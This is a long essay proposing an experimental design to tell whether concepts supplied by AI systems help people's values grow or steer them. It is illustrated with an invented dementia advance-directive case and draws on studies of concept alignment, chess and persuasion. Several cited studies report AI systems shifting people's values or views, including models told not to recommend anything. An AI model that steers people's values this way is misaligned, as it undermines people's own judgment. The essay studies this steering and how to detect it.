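# Testing value conclusions with parallel groups given different AI vocabularies

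## The problem: new concepts can change what people value

People use the concepts they have to work out what they value. Someone who has never met the idea of informed consent may feel uneasy about a doctor's conduct without being able to say what was wrong, or may not object at all. AI systems can now supply new concepts, and a person who asks a chatbot about a hard family decision will often come away with distinctions they had not drawn before. Some of these distinctions may help the person see what matters to them, while others may lead them to a conclusion they would have rejected had they started with different words. One proposal for telling these apart is to put the same question to several groups, give them concepts from different AI systems or none at all, and compare their conclusions. Nobody appears to have run such a test in full, so the evidence on whether it would work comes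 from partial versions and close analogues.

### How values depend on concepts

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical treatment of the simplest kind of dependence. In its example, Alice is crossing a city to get coffee. She prefers a small bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a closed courtyard that can be reached only through a building, and she doesn't know the building is unlocked. She goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes that Alice knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

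Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method for inferring what someone wants from what they do, makes the observer's mistake. It looks for the rewards R (how much each outcome is worth to the person) that best explain an observed path ζ, and it takes for granted that the person plans with the true rules of the world, T. Rane and colleagues infer the rewards together with the person's own simplified picture of the world, T̃:

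P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

They tested both methods on simulated mazes with shortcuts that some walkers did not notice. When a walker missed the shortcuts, the standard method confidently but wrongly inferred that she preferred the goal she could reach. The joint method inferred her preference correctly, even though she reached her favourite goal in only one of three mazes. One hundred people who watched the same paths made judgements much closer to the joint method's than to the standard method's. The paper also shows that the two methods can differ by at most γ·|R|max/(1−γ)² times the largest difference between T and T̃, where |R|max is the largest reward and γ is the weight on future rewards. The fraction γ/(1−γ)² is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99, so a small error about someone's concepts can become a very large error about their values if they plan far ahead.

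Alice's preferences never change in this model, though. A map of the unlocked doors would change what she does but not what she wants. The mazes therefore don't test the paper's wider claim that concepts limit what a person "is even capable of valuing". History is a better place to look for evidence about that claim.

In 1974 Carmita Wood left her job at a Cornell University physics laboratory after a professor had repeatedly touched her and made sexual gestures in front of her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she could say only that her reasons were personal, and the New York Department of Labor turned her down. The next year she went to a former colleague, Lin Farley, and Farley's feminist discussion group. Every woman there had been through something similar. They planned a public meeting, and when they needed a name for its subject, someone suggested "sexual harassment". These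 details come from Clanchy (2023), in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*. The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, treats the case as an extreme example of hermeneutical injustice, in which a person cannot make an important experience understood because people like her have had too small a part in making shared concepts. On Fricker's reading, Wood could not fully make sense of the experience even to herself.

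That last point is open to doubt. Clanchy notes that several commentators have asked why a woman who did not understand what had happened to her would seek out a feminist group. If Wood already knew that she had been wronged, the new phrase gave her a way to be heard, and the larger change was in other people, who had seen such conduct as flirting or office humour and now had a reason to class it as a wrong. On either reading, the new concept changed what some people objected to, and most people today would call the change an improvement.

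New concepts do not always improve people's judgment. Falbo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, argues that people can also go wrong through an overabundance of distorting concepts. Her example is Brock Turner, a Stanford student athlete who sexually assaulted an unconscious woman. Everybody had the concept of a rapist, but many people also had the concept of a "golden boy", which made it harder for them to see him as a rapist. So supplying a concept can keep people from applying a better one they already had.

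In Wood's case, the women who coined the term had lived through what it described, so they could check it against their own experience before they argued for it in public. People who receive a concept from an AI system are less able to check it this way.

### Concepts that people can learn from a machine

In *Alignment and Interpretability*, the AI researcher Been Kim (2023) compares the gap between people and machines to the gap between two cultures. Her example is the Korean word *jeong*, a bond somewhere between liking and loving that is never romantic and grows only with time. To fully understand it, a foreigner would have to learn a good deal about Korean culture. Kim expects the gap between human and machine concepts to be even wider. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report results consistent with this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*,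 which examines a network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent.

The best evidence on whether people can learn concepts that a machine has and they lack comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched its neural network for concepts missing from human chess. They represented a concept as a vector v in the network's internal activity, z. For a given position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with weaker lines it had explored, and looked for the sparsest v that scored the chosen line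 at least as high as the weaker ones at every step (v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻).

The researchers then tested whether each candidate concept was teachable. They used examples of the concept to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that lacked it, and kept the concept only if that version then did better on unseen positions. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. A novelty test removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, keeping a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than patterns from human games did.

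Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four of the surviving concepts, 13 in total. They solved a set of puzzles, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They saw only positions and moves, without labels or explanations.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
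| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. They improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and they concede that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. When they taught the concepts to a neural network, they could compare the result with training the same network on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which improved it much less. They had no such comparison for the grandmasters, so it is unclear how much of the players' gain came from the particular concepts and how much from any exposure to unusual chess.

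The "correct" answer in this study was also AlphaZero's answer. That is a fair standard for chess, since the program plays better than any human. Questions about values have no comparable objective measure, so if people come to agree with the system that taught them, we still need to explain why they agree. The study also doesn't show that AI systems have concepts about how to live that nobody has thought of, but the problem doesn't depend on this, because a concept can change someone's values if it is new to that person.

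### Extending a concept takes values

If people and machines have different concepts, it seems natural to align their concepts before their values, as *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) argues. A young child will believe that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each, because the child has no concept of volume. An adult and that child will find it hard to agree on how to divide the juice fairly, even if both want to be fair.

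In *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, Robert Miles gives a reason to doubt that anyone can keep the two steps apart. He criticizes a research proposal called ELK (eliciting latent knowledge), which partly aims to avoid the problem of teaching human values to an AI system. The system would learn only human concepts, from a large set of factual questions with true answers. The set would include questions like "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" but not "Should we go ahead with this plan?" People could then ask the system what a plan would lead to and judge the plan for themselves.

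Miles points out that some plans lead to situations so strange that the old concepts no longer settle the factual questions. People then revise their concepts in ways that depend on what they care about. The training questions leave out these revisions by design, so a system could learn every present human concept accurately and still be unable to predict how people would extend those concepts. For example, once ventilators could keep a heart beating after the brain had stopped working, the old concept of death no longer gave a clear answer, and people's concern for patients, families and organ donation influenced how they revised it.

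Many extensions of a concept are easy. Stuart Armstrong, a guest on episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), contrasts a car in a slightly different colour, which is plainly still a car, with a change in someone's whole picture of the world, where "it's really not clear what to do". *Implications of automated ontology identification* puts Miles's point as a question, asking where the information about values came from if a system did correctly extend human concepts from value-neutral data. One reply is that it came from the assumption that each concept has a true boundary, which a careful enough learner could approach step by step. That assumption may be right for "diamond", but it is much less plausible for "harm", "consent" or "the same person", the concepts that moral questions depend on. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* argues that different ways of extending a value system's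 concepts may yield different verdicts, and that people may care about one way because it is theirs and not because it is objectively correct.

If concepts shape values and values shape how people extend their concepts, then specifying values permanently at an early stage would freeze both where they were. This is one reason to deliberate first. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes a passage from *The Precipice* in which the philosopher Toby Ord uses the name "the Long Reflection" for a period when humanity, once safe from threats to its survival, considers which future it wants. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) also opposes locking in current values, but would hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that change their priorities in response to moral argument. Under either plan, AI systems would probably supply many of the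 concepts.

Whoever supplies the concepts may shape the conclusion, intentionally or not, even without recommending anything, and more time does not remove this problem. For example, once people describe someone before and after dementia as "two parties", the question of what the first may impose on the second already sounds like a question about contracts. People who adopt the phrase will also use it when they judge whether their new view is better than their old one. They will say they see the matter more clearly whether they have gained an insight or picked up a bias, so asking them does little to show which has happened.

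### The proposed test and its terms

The proposed test puts one question to many groups and compares the answers of groups given different concepts. A *concept supplier* is an AI system or a person that gives deliberators new concepts. Each supplier provides a *vocabulary*, a set of concepts with definitions and examples but no recommendation. The organisers assign each group to an *arm*, the set of groups that receive the same treatment. Several arms work with vocabularies from different AI systems. Groups in the *no-AI arm* deliberate with no AI system and no new vocabulary. Groups in the *human-vocabulary arm* get new concepts written by people, so that the organisers can separate the effect of new concepts from the effect of AI. Every group returns a *verdict*, which is its answer to the question and doesn't include its reasons or its ranking of values. In a later *swap phase*, groups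 receive another arm's vocabulary and reconsider. *Convergence* means agreement between arms, within a margin fixed in advance, on verdicts, value rankings or reasons.

The organisers hope to learn whether people's values grew or whether someone steered them. *Value growth* is a change in values that improves on the earlier ones by a standard the person could accept. That standard is disputed, including whether agreement has any bearing on it. *Steering* is a change in values explained by the supplier's influence and not by good reasons, whether or not anyone intended it. Convergence would be evidence against steering if the suppliers were unrelated, because they would have to steer people to the same place by chance. But AI systems that learned from much the same text could easily exert a *shared pull*, which is a common influence that moves several arms the same way for reasons unrelated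 to value growth.

### An invented example: instructions before dementia

The following case and its three vocabularies are invented. Ruth, a retired teacher, learns that she has early Alzheimer's disease. She signs instructions telling doctors not to treat her for pneumonia once she no longer recognises her children, because she does not want to live like that. Six years later she no longer recognises them, but she enjoys the garden and the radio. When she catches pneumonia, she asks the nurse to make her better. The groups in the test get a general question: may a person sign instructions that bind their later self after dementia has changed what they want?

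Suppose three AI systems each supply a vocabulary. The *parties vocabulary* describes the earlier and later selves as different parties. It includes the terms "signer", "successor" and "absent party", the last meaning someone who is affected by an agreement but had no say in making it. The *continuity vocabulary* measures how much connects the two selves. A "thread" is an attachment, habit or aim that lasts from one time to another, and "carry-over" is the share of a person's threads that survive, so groups that use this vocabulary will tend to ask how much of the earlier Ruth remains. The *care vocabulary* describes a life as partly in the family's care. "Keepers" are the relatives who share responsibility for how that life goes, and an "entrusted wish" is one that a person has left to the keepers to interpret.

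Verdict V is the answer that the later self may override the instructions. A group with the parties vocabulary might reach V because nobody may sign away an absent party's treatment. A group with the continuity vocabulary might reach it because too little carries over for the signature to bind. A group with the care vocabulary might reach it because Ruth's children, as her keepers, hear her asking for help. None of the vocabularies guarantees V. For example, a group with the parties vocabulary could count the signer as a party too, with a claim of her own, and decide that her successor has no right to cancel it.

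## How such a test would be designed

In *AI Moral Enhancement*, Volkman and Gabriels (2023) propose a method of moral education that is a precursor to this test. A user would debate with several AI interlocutors, each trained in a different moral tradition, and the interlocutors would also debate with one another. For example, a virtual Epictetus, trained on the Stoic philosopher's works and the commentaries on them, might argue against a virtual Confucius. Volkman and Gabriels reject a single neutral adviser because nobody has a finished morality to build into it, and because people who let a machine do their moral thinking would lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes. They would measure success as a teacher does with a philosophy student, by the clarity, cogency, profundity and sensitivity of what the user says.

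The proposed test also uses several suppliers with different outlooks, but it keeps them apart. Someone who spends a month arguing with both Epictetus and Confucius may become wiser, but nobody could tell which of them changed her mind, or whether she would have reached the same view with only one. The test's organisers need to know this, so they give each group at most one vocabulary until the swap phase. Volkman and Gabriels don't, because they care about how well people reason rather than what they conclude.

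Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, came closest to running such a test. They asked 200 adults in the United States to advise strangers on three real dilemmas. Before advising on the second, participants either discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or read a fixed text compiled from the three models' answers. After each dilemma, they filled in a questionnaire about their values. This was only a partial version of the test because participants worked alone, nobody gave them a vocabulary to learn, and every condition involved AI. It still offers working answers to several of the design problems below.

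### Choosing the question and registering the analysis

The question should be one on which people disagree and might still change their minds. If nearly everyone already agreed, the groups would reach the same answer regardless of vocabulary. Drug researchers call a trial's ability to detect a real difference "assay sensitivity". The organisers can check for it in a pilot by giving some groups deliberately one-sided vocabularies and measuring how far apart their verdicts move. There is some reason to expect movement, since *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports that people who talked with a duty-based or a consequence-based AI system shifted towards its principles, compared with a control group.

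The dementia question suits this test. Much of the debate on it goes back to a real patient, Margo, whose case Sergeant (2024) recounts in *The problem of value change*. Margo had advanced Alzheimer's disease and could not remember her caretakers' names, but she was among the happiest people her observer had ever met. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that she had once signed instructions refusing treatment in that condition, and argued that such instructions should be followed. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disagrees, holding that patients who still value things keep authority over how others treat them, even if they need help to act on those values (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*).

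Before recruiting anyone, the organisers publish the question, the main measure, the margin within which arms count as agreeing, and the analysis. This matters more than in an ordinary experiment because the design allows so many comparisons that anyone who wanted to report convergence could probably find some. Five arms make ten pairs, and comparing each pair on three measures (verdicts, value rankings and reasons) at two times gives 60 comparisons.

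### Choosing the suppliers and obtaining the vocabularies

The three AI suppliers should differ in developer, training data and moral tradition. Different developers are easy to find, but their systems will have learned from much of the same text. To make the systems differ more, the organisers could borrow from Volkman and Gabriels and train each one further on a single body of writing. For example, they could use contract theory for the parties vocabulary, theories of personal identity for the continuity vocabulary, and the ethics of care for the care vocabulary. The systems would still share most of their earlier training.

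This also confounds the company with the tradition. If one company's system writes the continuity vocabulary and another's writes the care vocabulary, a difference between the two arms could come from either. To separate them, the organisers would need each system to write a vocabulary in each tradition, which means nine AI arms instead of three. With three, they can find that the choice of supplier mattered but not why.

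All three systems get the same instructions. The organisers might ask for ten concepts that would help someone think about the question, each with a definition, an example and a case it does not fit. They might also tell the systems not to give an opinion about what anyone should do. The organisers should use the first answer that follows the format, because asking 20 times and keeping the set they liked best would make the vocabulary partly theirs.

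Two editors then delete any remaining recommendations, and outsiders read the result and guess which verdict its author favours. A definition of "absent party" as someone whose rights an agreement ignores would fail this check, because "ignores" is an accusation. A better definition is "someone affected by an agreement who had no say in it". Some lean will remain, because anyone who accepts that the later Ruth is an absent party has a reason to discount the signature, and editors can't remove that reason without removing the concept.

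Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that banning recommendations is not enough to stop a model from influencing people's values. They told the models to act as thinking partners, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them", and to advocate no values. All three models still moved people's priorities towards personal interests and away from social ones, compared with the fixed text. The organisers should therefore publish the outsiders' guesses alongside the results. Agreement on V is unsurprising if outsiders thought that all three vocabularies favoured V, but much more interesting if they thought that one favoured the opposite verdict.

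Bioethics offers plenty of concepts for the human-vocabulary arm. Dworkin distinguishes "critical interests", which concern how a person's life goes as a whole, from "experiential interests" in day-to-day enjoyment. "Precedent autonomy" is the authority of decisions that someone made while still competent. The ethicist Karin Jongsma separates choosing new values from losing old ones to a disease, and Jaworska's "capacity to value" can remain after a patient loses the ability to put values into practice. Dworkin's and Jongsma's concepts mostly favour following the signed instructions, while Jaworska's favours the later self's wishes, so the set should include both kinds. The editors put this set in the same format as the others, and the organisers leave out participants who already know the terms.

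One weakness of this design is that AI systems have very probably learned from the same philosophers, and the invented continuity vocabulary is close to what philosophers call psychological continuity. An AI arm and the human-vocabulary arm might then agree because one set of concepts derives from the other. Hiring people to invent concepts without AI help would reduce the overlap, though they would have read some of the same books.

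### Assigning people to the five arms

The organisers assign people to groups at random and then groups to arms at random. Each arm needs many groups, because one persuasive member can sway a whole group. For the same reason, the analysis has to treat each group as a single observation.

Everyone first reads a plain, human-written factsheet about dementia. Groups with a vocabulary then practise it on an unrelated case, while groups in the no-AI arm discuss that case in their own words for the same length of time. Keeping the times equal avoids a problem in the study by Rahman and colleagues, where people who talked with a model spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on that stage of the study than people who read the fixed text. The researchers could not separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the extra time.

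| Comparison | What it isolates | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| No-AI arm, before and after | Change without any new vocabulary | Discussion, the factsheet, and answering the same kind of question twice |
| Human-vocabulary arm and no-AI arm | Having a new set of concepts | New concepts in general and these concepts in particular |
| An AI arm and human-vocabulary arm | Getting the concepts from AI | The AI source and the particular concepts it supplied |
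| Two AI arms | The choice of AI supplier | Developer, training data and tradition |
| An AI arm and no-AI arm | The whole effect of an AI vocabulary | New concepts and their AI source |

The no-AI arm is an imperfect control because most participants will have used AI before the study, but without this arm researchers couldn't tell how much ordinary discussion would have changed people's views.

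### A fixed glossary or a live conversation

The organisers can give each group a printed glossary or let the group talk with the AI system. Every group in the arm gets the same glossary, and the editors can check it beforehand. In a conversation, the system might make a recommendation or agree with whoever types most.

A glossary test would probably understate how much AI systems influence people in ordinary use, because people usually get concepts from AI by talking to it, and conversation seems to have more influence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with almost 77,000 British adults, in which AI systems tried to change people's minds on political issues. Conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message with one model and 52 per cent more with another. Those systems had instructions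 to persuade, so the figures may not carry over to a system that only explains concepts. Rahman and colleagues gave no such instructions, but also found that conversation moved people in a way that reading did not.

Live conversation also means that the groups in an arm may not share a vocabulary. Rahman and colleagues compared each participant's advice with the messages that participant had received and with messages the same model had sent to someone else about the same dilemma. The advice was closer to the participant's own messages, so people had picked up something specific to their own exchange. But the model's messages were very alike. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, one model's replies to different people had an average similarity between 0.88 and 0.90, compared with between 0.49 and 0.56 for the messages people wrote. The groups in an arm with live conversation would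 therefore share a core of concepts, with variations around it.

The glossary is the better choice for a first test because, if the arms' results differ, the organisers can check exactly what each arm received. They could then repeat the test with live conversation in a few groups per arm. The system would explain its own terms on request, and a person would do the same in the human-vocabulary arm.

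### What blinding can hide

In the best drug trials, neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the real drug. In *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, Axelsson (2025) points out that this is rarely possible with treatments like physiotherapy, because patients know which exercises they are doing, but that researchers can still withhold much other information from many of the people involved. The same is true of a test that gives groups different AI vocabularies.

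The organisers can hide who wrote a glossary. They tell groups in all four vocabulary arms only that someone has prepared a set of terms for the exercise, so trust or distrust of AI cannot affect the groups' verdicts. The organisers can also avoid mentioning the other arms and what they expect to find. Rahman and colleagues hid the model's name from participants and revealed the interest in changing values only at the end. The test should end similarly, with a full explanation and a chance for participants to withdraw their answers. Before that explanation, the organisers should ask participants to guess where the terms came from, to check whether the source stayed hidden.

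Each group will know whether it has a glossary, and its facilitator will know which words it uses. Anyone who reads a transcript full of "successors" and "absent parties" can tell at once which arm it came from. If the vocabulary is supplied in live conversation, it is also hard to hide that the supplier is an AI system. A test that does hide this measures only the influence of the words, whereas people outside the test usually know when their concepts come from a machine and may trust them more or less for it.

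### Deliberating and recording the results

Each person first answers the question privately with a number from 0 (the instructions must stand) to 100 (the later self may override them). The group then receives its vocabulary, practises using it, discusses Ruth's case and the general question, and votes on a verdict. Afterwards, everyone privately gives a second number and writes their reasons before seeing anyone else's.

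To measure how people rank their values, Rahman and colleagues used a standard questionnaire of 57 short descriptions of people, which participants rate by how much each is like them. They split it into three forms of 19 so that nobody saw the same description twice, and checked with another 100 people that the forms gave similar scores. They also subtracted each person's average rating from that person's scores, because someone who rates everything 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates everything 3. This correction can mislead, because concern for others appeared to fall after the conversations when its uncorrected scores had hardly changed and people had rated most other things higher. The organisers should report both corrected and uncorrected scores. They should also have participants rank considerations closer to the case, such as present comfort, keeping control of one's life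 and sparing the family, described in words that appear in none of the vocabularies.

The organisers also need to count how often groups use their terms. Axelsson warns that when researchers deliver treatments badly, the treatments look equivalent even if they really differ. Careless work makes it harder to get the hoped-for result in most experiments, but in this one it would produce convergence, since groups that ignore their glossaries are in effect all in the no-AI arm. The main analysis should still include every group in its assigned arm. A second analysis can include only the groups that used their terms, though these groups may differ in other ways, such as education.

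### Measuring change and testing for agreement

The quantity to estimate is each arm's change from its own starting point minus the change in the no-AI arm. Rahman and colleagues use the same formula with their fixed-text condition in place of a no-AI arm. If m(a, t) is the average score of arm a at time t, N is the no-AI arm and time 0 is the start, then:

τ(a, t) = [m(a, t) − m(a, 0)] − [m(N, t) − m(N, 0)]

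Suppose the average rises from 44 to 66 in the parties arm, from 47 to 65 in the continuity arm, and from 46 to 53 in the no-AI arm. Subtracting the no-AI arm's 7-point rise gives an effect of 22 − 7 = 15 points for the parties vocabulary and 18 − 7 = 11 points for the continuity vocabulary. These effects differ by 4 points, and would do so whatever happened in the no-AI arm, because the same number is subtracted from both. Researchers therefore don't need the no-AI arm to tell whether two AI arms agree, but they do need it to tell whether ordinary discussion would have produced the shared result anyway.

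If the arms differ by 4 points and the gap is not significantly different from zero, this does not show that they agree. A non-significant result can mean that there is no real difference or that the study was too small to find one, and the smaller the study, the easier such a result is to get. The usual approach would still be to report agreement, which *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes as one of the most widespread mistakes in science.

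An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The organisers choose a margin, say 10 points, and assume at the start that the arms differ by at least that much. They then test whether they can rule out that the parties arm is 10 or more points above the continuity arm, and separately whether they can rule out that it is 10 or more points below. The arms count as agreeing only if both tests succeed. This is the same as checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap lies wholly between −10 and 10.

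Combined with the ordinary test, this gives the four outcomes that Lakens (2017) sets out in *Equivalence Tests*. With few groups, the interval around the 4-point gap might run from −13 to 21, and the result is undetermined. With more groups, it might run from −1 to 9, and the arms agree. With many more, it might run from 2 to 6, and the arms differ significantly but still count as agreeing, because the difference is real but too small to matter. The fourth outcome is a clear difference, such as a gap of 15 with an interval from 11 to 19.

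A study can find no significant difference between AI models even when their effects differ considerably, and Rahman and colleagues rightly do not treat their own non-significant result as proof that there was no difference. The largest gap they found between the effects of two models was 0.145 points on the questionnaire's six-point scale, and their study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.372. Those numbers imply a 90 per cent interval for the largest gap of roughly −0.07 to 0.36. The effects were only 0.31 to 0.43, so the data are consistent with all three models having equal influence, but also with one having several times the influence of another.

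Someone who picks the margin after seeing the data can often pick the conclusion. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, which reanalyses studies of jurors and AI advice, tested two non-significant results against a margin of 0.20 standard deviations. The first passed easily, but would have failed with a margin of 0.10. The second failed with a p value of 0.051, but would have passed with a margin of 0.25.

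Axelsson describes a common rule for treatments, which sets the margin at no more than half the smallest plausible effect of the standard treatment over a placebo. The pilot with one-sided vocabularies can supply the equivalent effect for this test. If it shows that a vocabulary can shift answers by at least 20 points, the organisers can defend a margin of about 10 at most. Lakens suggests that psychologists without a better guide use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. That would be unwise here, because a poorly funded test would then have a wide margin and could find agreement between arms even if the vocabularies had made their answers very different. However, a narrower margin requires more observations, and halving it roughly quadruples the number.

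The organisers must also test every pair of arms, because two arms can each agree with a third without agreeing with each other. If three arms average 50, 58 and 66, each is within 10 points of the next, but the outer two are 16 apart. The organisers should report the spread within each arm as well, because an arm in which everyone answers 50 has the same mean as one that splits evenly between 0 and 100. In Rahman and colleagues' study, participants moved in the same direction on average but showed no detectable convergence on a common ranking of values.

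### Comparing conclusions stated in different words

One group concludes that "a signer cannot bind an absent party" and another that "too little carries over for the signature to hold". The organisers can't tell from the sentences alone whether these groups agree.

The most dependable method is to ask the groups for verdicts on concrete cases described in everyday words. Even if they agree about Ruth, small changes to her case can separate groups that reached V for different reasons. If her children disagree about what she is asking for, groups with the care vocabulary should hesitate, since they relied on the keepers' understanding of her, while groups with the parties vocabulary have no reason to. If she has stopped recognising her children but still corrects the nurse's grammar and worries about her old pupils, groups with the continuity vocabulary may now decide that the signature binds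 her, because much of her earlier self carries over.

Sergeant offers a useful pair of cases. Carl, a teacher, once cared for a grandmother who stopped recognising him, and he tells his doctor that he would refuse life-extending treatment if he reached that stage. In one version, a car crash erases his memory of her illness, and he no longer sees why recognising his family should matter. In the other, Alzheimer's disease erases the same memory, and he says that he enjoys the life he has left. Sergeant thinks it is clear that we should respect his new wishes after the crash, and argues from this that we should also take them seriously in the dementia case. Carl chose neither change, so a group that treats the two versions differently must be relying on something other than his lack of choice.

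Reasons are harder to compare than verdicts. Translators can put each group's reasons into plain language, and a second team, who see only the translations, can judge which reasons are the same. The translators will see the special terms, but they don't need to know who supplied them or what the organisers expect. The second team should also try to guess which group wrote each text, to check whether the translations hide the groups' vocabularies. Two people should each translate every text, working separately. If two translations of the same text differ as much as translations from different groups do, the comparison can't be used. The organisers shouldn't use an AI system to translate, because it could make all the groups sound alike.

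Translation can also lose the point of a concept. A translator might render "the successor is an absent party" as "Ruth, later on, had no say in the instructions she signed". That is close to nonsense, because in plain English the later Ruth is the same woman who signed, so she did have a say. The group was questioning whether she is the same woman. Sergeant openly assumes, as everyday language does, that someone with dementia remains the same person, and notes that medicine and the law do so too. "Entrusted wish" has a similar problem. Translated as "a wish she left her family to interpret", it sounds like an ordinary wish that her family helps with, when the group may have meant that the wish was incomplete until the family interpreted it. If a translator reduces both ideas to "her family should decide what she would want", groups with different reasons will appear to agree. One safeguard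 is to show each group its translation, ask what is missing, and have the second team compare the corrected versions.

### The swap phase and the later measurement

For the swap phase, the organisers choose each group's new vocabulary at random, while ensuring that every vocabulary comes first as often as it comes second. Groups from the no-AI arm get a vocabulary for the first time. Some groups in every arm have a second round of discussion without a new vocabulary, because people sometimes change their minds just from talking for longer.

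Some groups could get the parties vocabulary and then the continuity vocabulary, and others could get them in the opposite order. If both sets of groups end up with the same verdict, the order made no difference, and the verdict depends on the concepts. If the groups keep their original verdicts, the first vocabulary may have fixed how members see the case, or members may not want to give up a position they voted for. If each group moves to the verdict its second vocabulary favours, people are probably following whichever vocabulary they heard last, which would be a strong sign of steering.

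After the swap, some participants know two vocabularies, so they can judge a translation better than anyone else in the test. The organisers can ask them whether "too little carries over" and "the successor is an absent party" express the same objection and, if not, which cases would show the difference.

Everyone answers again weeks later, alone and without a glossary, about new cases, because a test that measured only once could mistake a passing mood for a lasting change or miss a slow one. The evidence on how long such effects last is mixed. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, the shift had almost vanished by the next dilemma in the same session. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of one model's effect on political views remained after a month. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios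 with a chatbot instructed to change their judgments, and the effect was larger two weeks later than on the day. The systems in the last two studies were designed to persuade, which may be why their effects lasted, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

By then, most groups have had two vocabularies, so only the groups that did not swap can show the lasting effect of a single vocabulary. Some people will not come back. Filling the gaps with their last recorded answers is a bad solution, as Axelsson explains, because it makes the intervals too narrow and often pulls the estimated difference between arms towards zero. Both errors make false agreement more likely.

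### Reading the results

The table below assumes that the organisers used an equivalence test to establish each agreement and an ordinary test of difference to establish each disagreement. With ten pairs of arms, many real experiments would leave it unclear whether some pairs agree or disagree, and so would fit none of the rows.

| Result | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|
| All five arms agree | Careful discussion leads to this answer from any starting concepts. The vocabularies had little influence on this question. All the participants share a culture that favours the answer. |
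| Only the AI arms agree | The AI systems exert a shared pull. The AI vocabularies brought out something that the other groups missed. |
| Every arm differs | The suppliers steered people in different directions. The question has several defensible answers. Each vocabulary captured only part of the problem. |
| Arms agree on verdicts but not reasons | Several good arguments lead to one answer. People already favoured the answer and used whatever words they had to defend it. The translators made similar reasons look different. |
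| Agreement appears only after the swap | The groups needed more than one vocabulary to see the whole problem. Long discussion wore people down into a compromise. The arms now share concepts and no longer give independent answers. |

Other records from the test can rule out some of these. If the pilot moved people's verdicts and the transcripts are full of the new terms, it is hard to argue that the vocabularies had little influence. If groups that repeated the discussion with nothing new also moved toward agreement, less of the late agreement can be attributed to the swap. The second row is harder to resolve. Suppose groups from the no-AI arm receive an AI vocabulary in the swap phase and promptly adopt the AI arms' verdict. This could happen either because the vocabulary showed them something they had missed or because it pulled them toward that verdict.

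## The view that agreement is evidence of value growth

Suppose the groups with the parties, continuity and care vocabularies all reach verdict V, that the later self may override the instructions. Some people would take this as evidence that V improves on what the groups thought before. The three vocabularies describe Ruth's situation very differently, so if the words had determined the verdicts, the groups should have reached different ones. People who hold this view think agreement should raise our confidence in V without proving it right, much as we would be more confident in a result that several laboratories got with different equipment.

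### Results that survive a change of method

Philosophers of science call this kind of reasoning robustness analysis. Levins (1966) gave an early statement of it in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. Every mathematical model of a population omits or distorts something, so a result may come from the model's simplifications rather than from nature. Levins therefore proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways, and trusting the results they share ("our truth is the intersection of independent lies").

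One of his examples is the claim that species evolve to live in a wider range of conditions when their environment is uncertain. His first model had two distinct environments, and his second had a continuous range of them. Both ignored genetics, so he added a third model with a gene that comes in two forms. All three supported the claim.

He contrasts this with the claim that a population that breeds faster will be smaller on average. Two models agreed on that result too, but they did so because they shared a flaw, the unintended assumption that a high breeding rate also makes an overcrowded population crash faster. In the simpler model, a term for outside predators could reverse the result.

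Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, turned the idea into a general method. Researchers approach a question in several independent ways, look for what stays the same, find out how far it holds, and explain the cases where it fails. He justifies the method by noting that if an argument has five steps, each with a 10 per cent chance of error, all five are sound only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), whereas three independent methods with the same chance of error all go wrong only once in a thousand times (0.1³). Wimsatt warns that researchers who wrongly presume independence will find "illusory robustness".

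The method may not need complete independence. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed that pollen grains suspended in water kept moving. He thought the unusual shape of that plant's pollen might be the cause, so he tried pollen from other plants, and it moved too. To test whether the cause was some force in living things, he tried powdered minerals, and they also moved. Almost 80 years later, Einstein explained the motion as an effect of moving molecules in the liquid.

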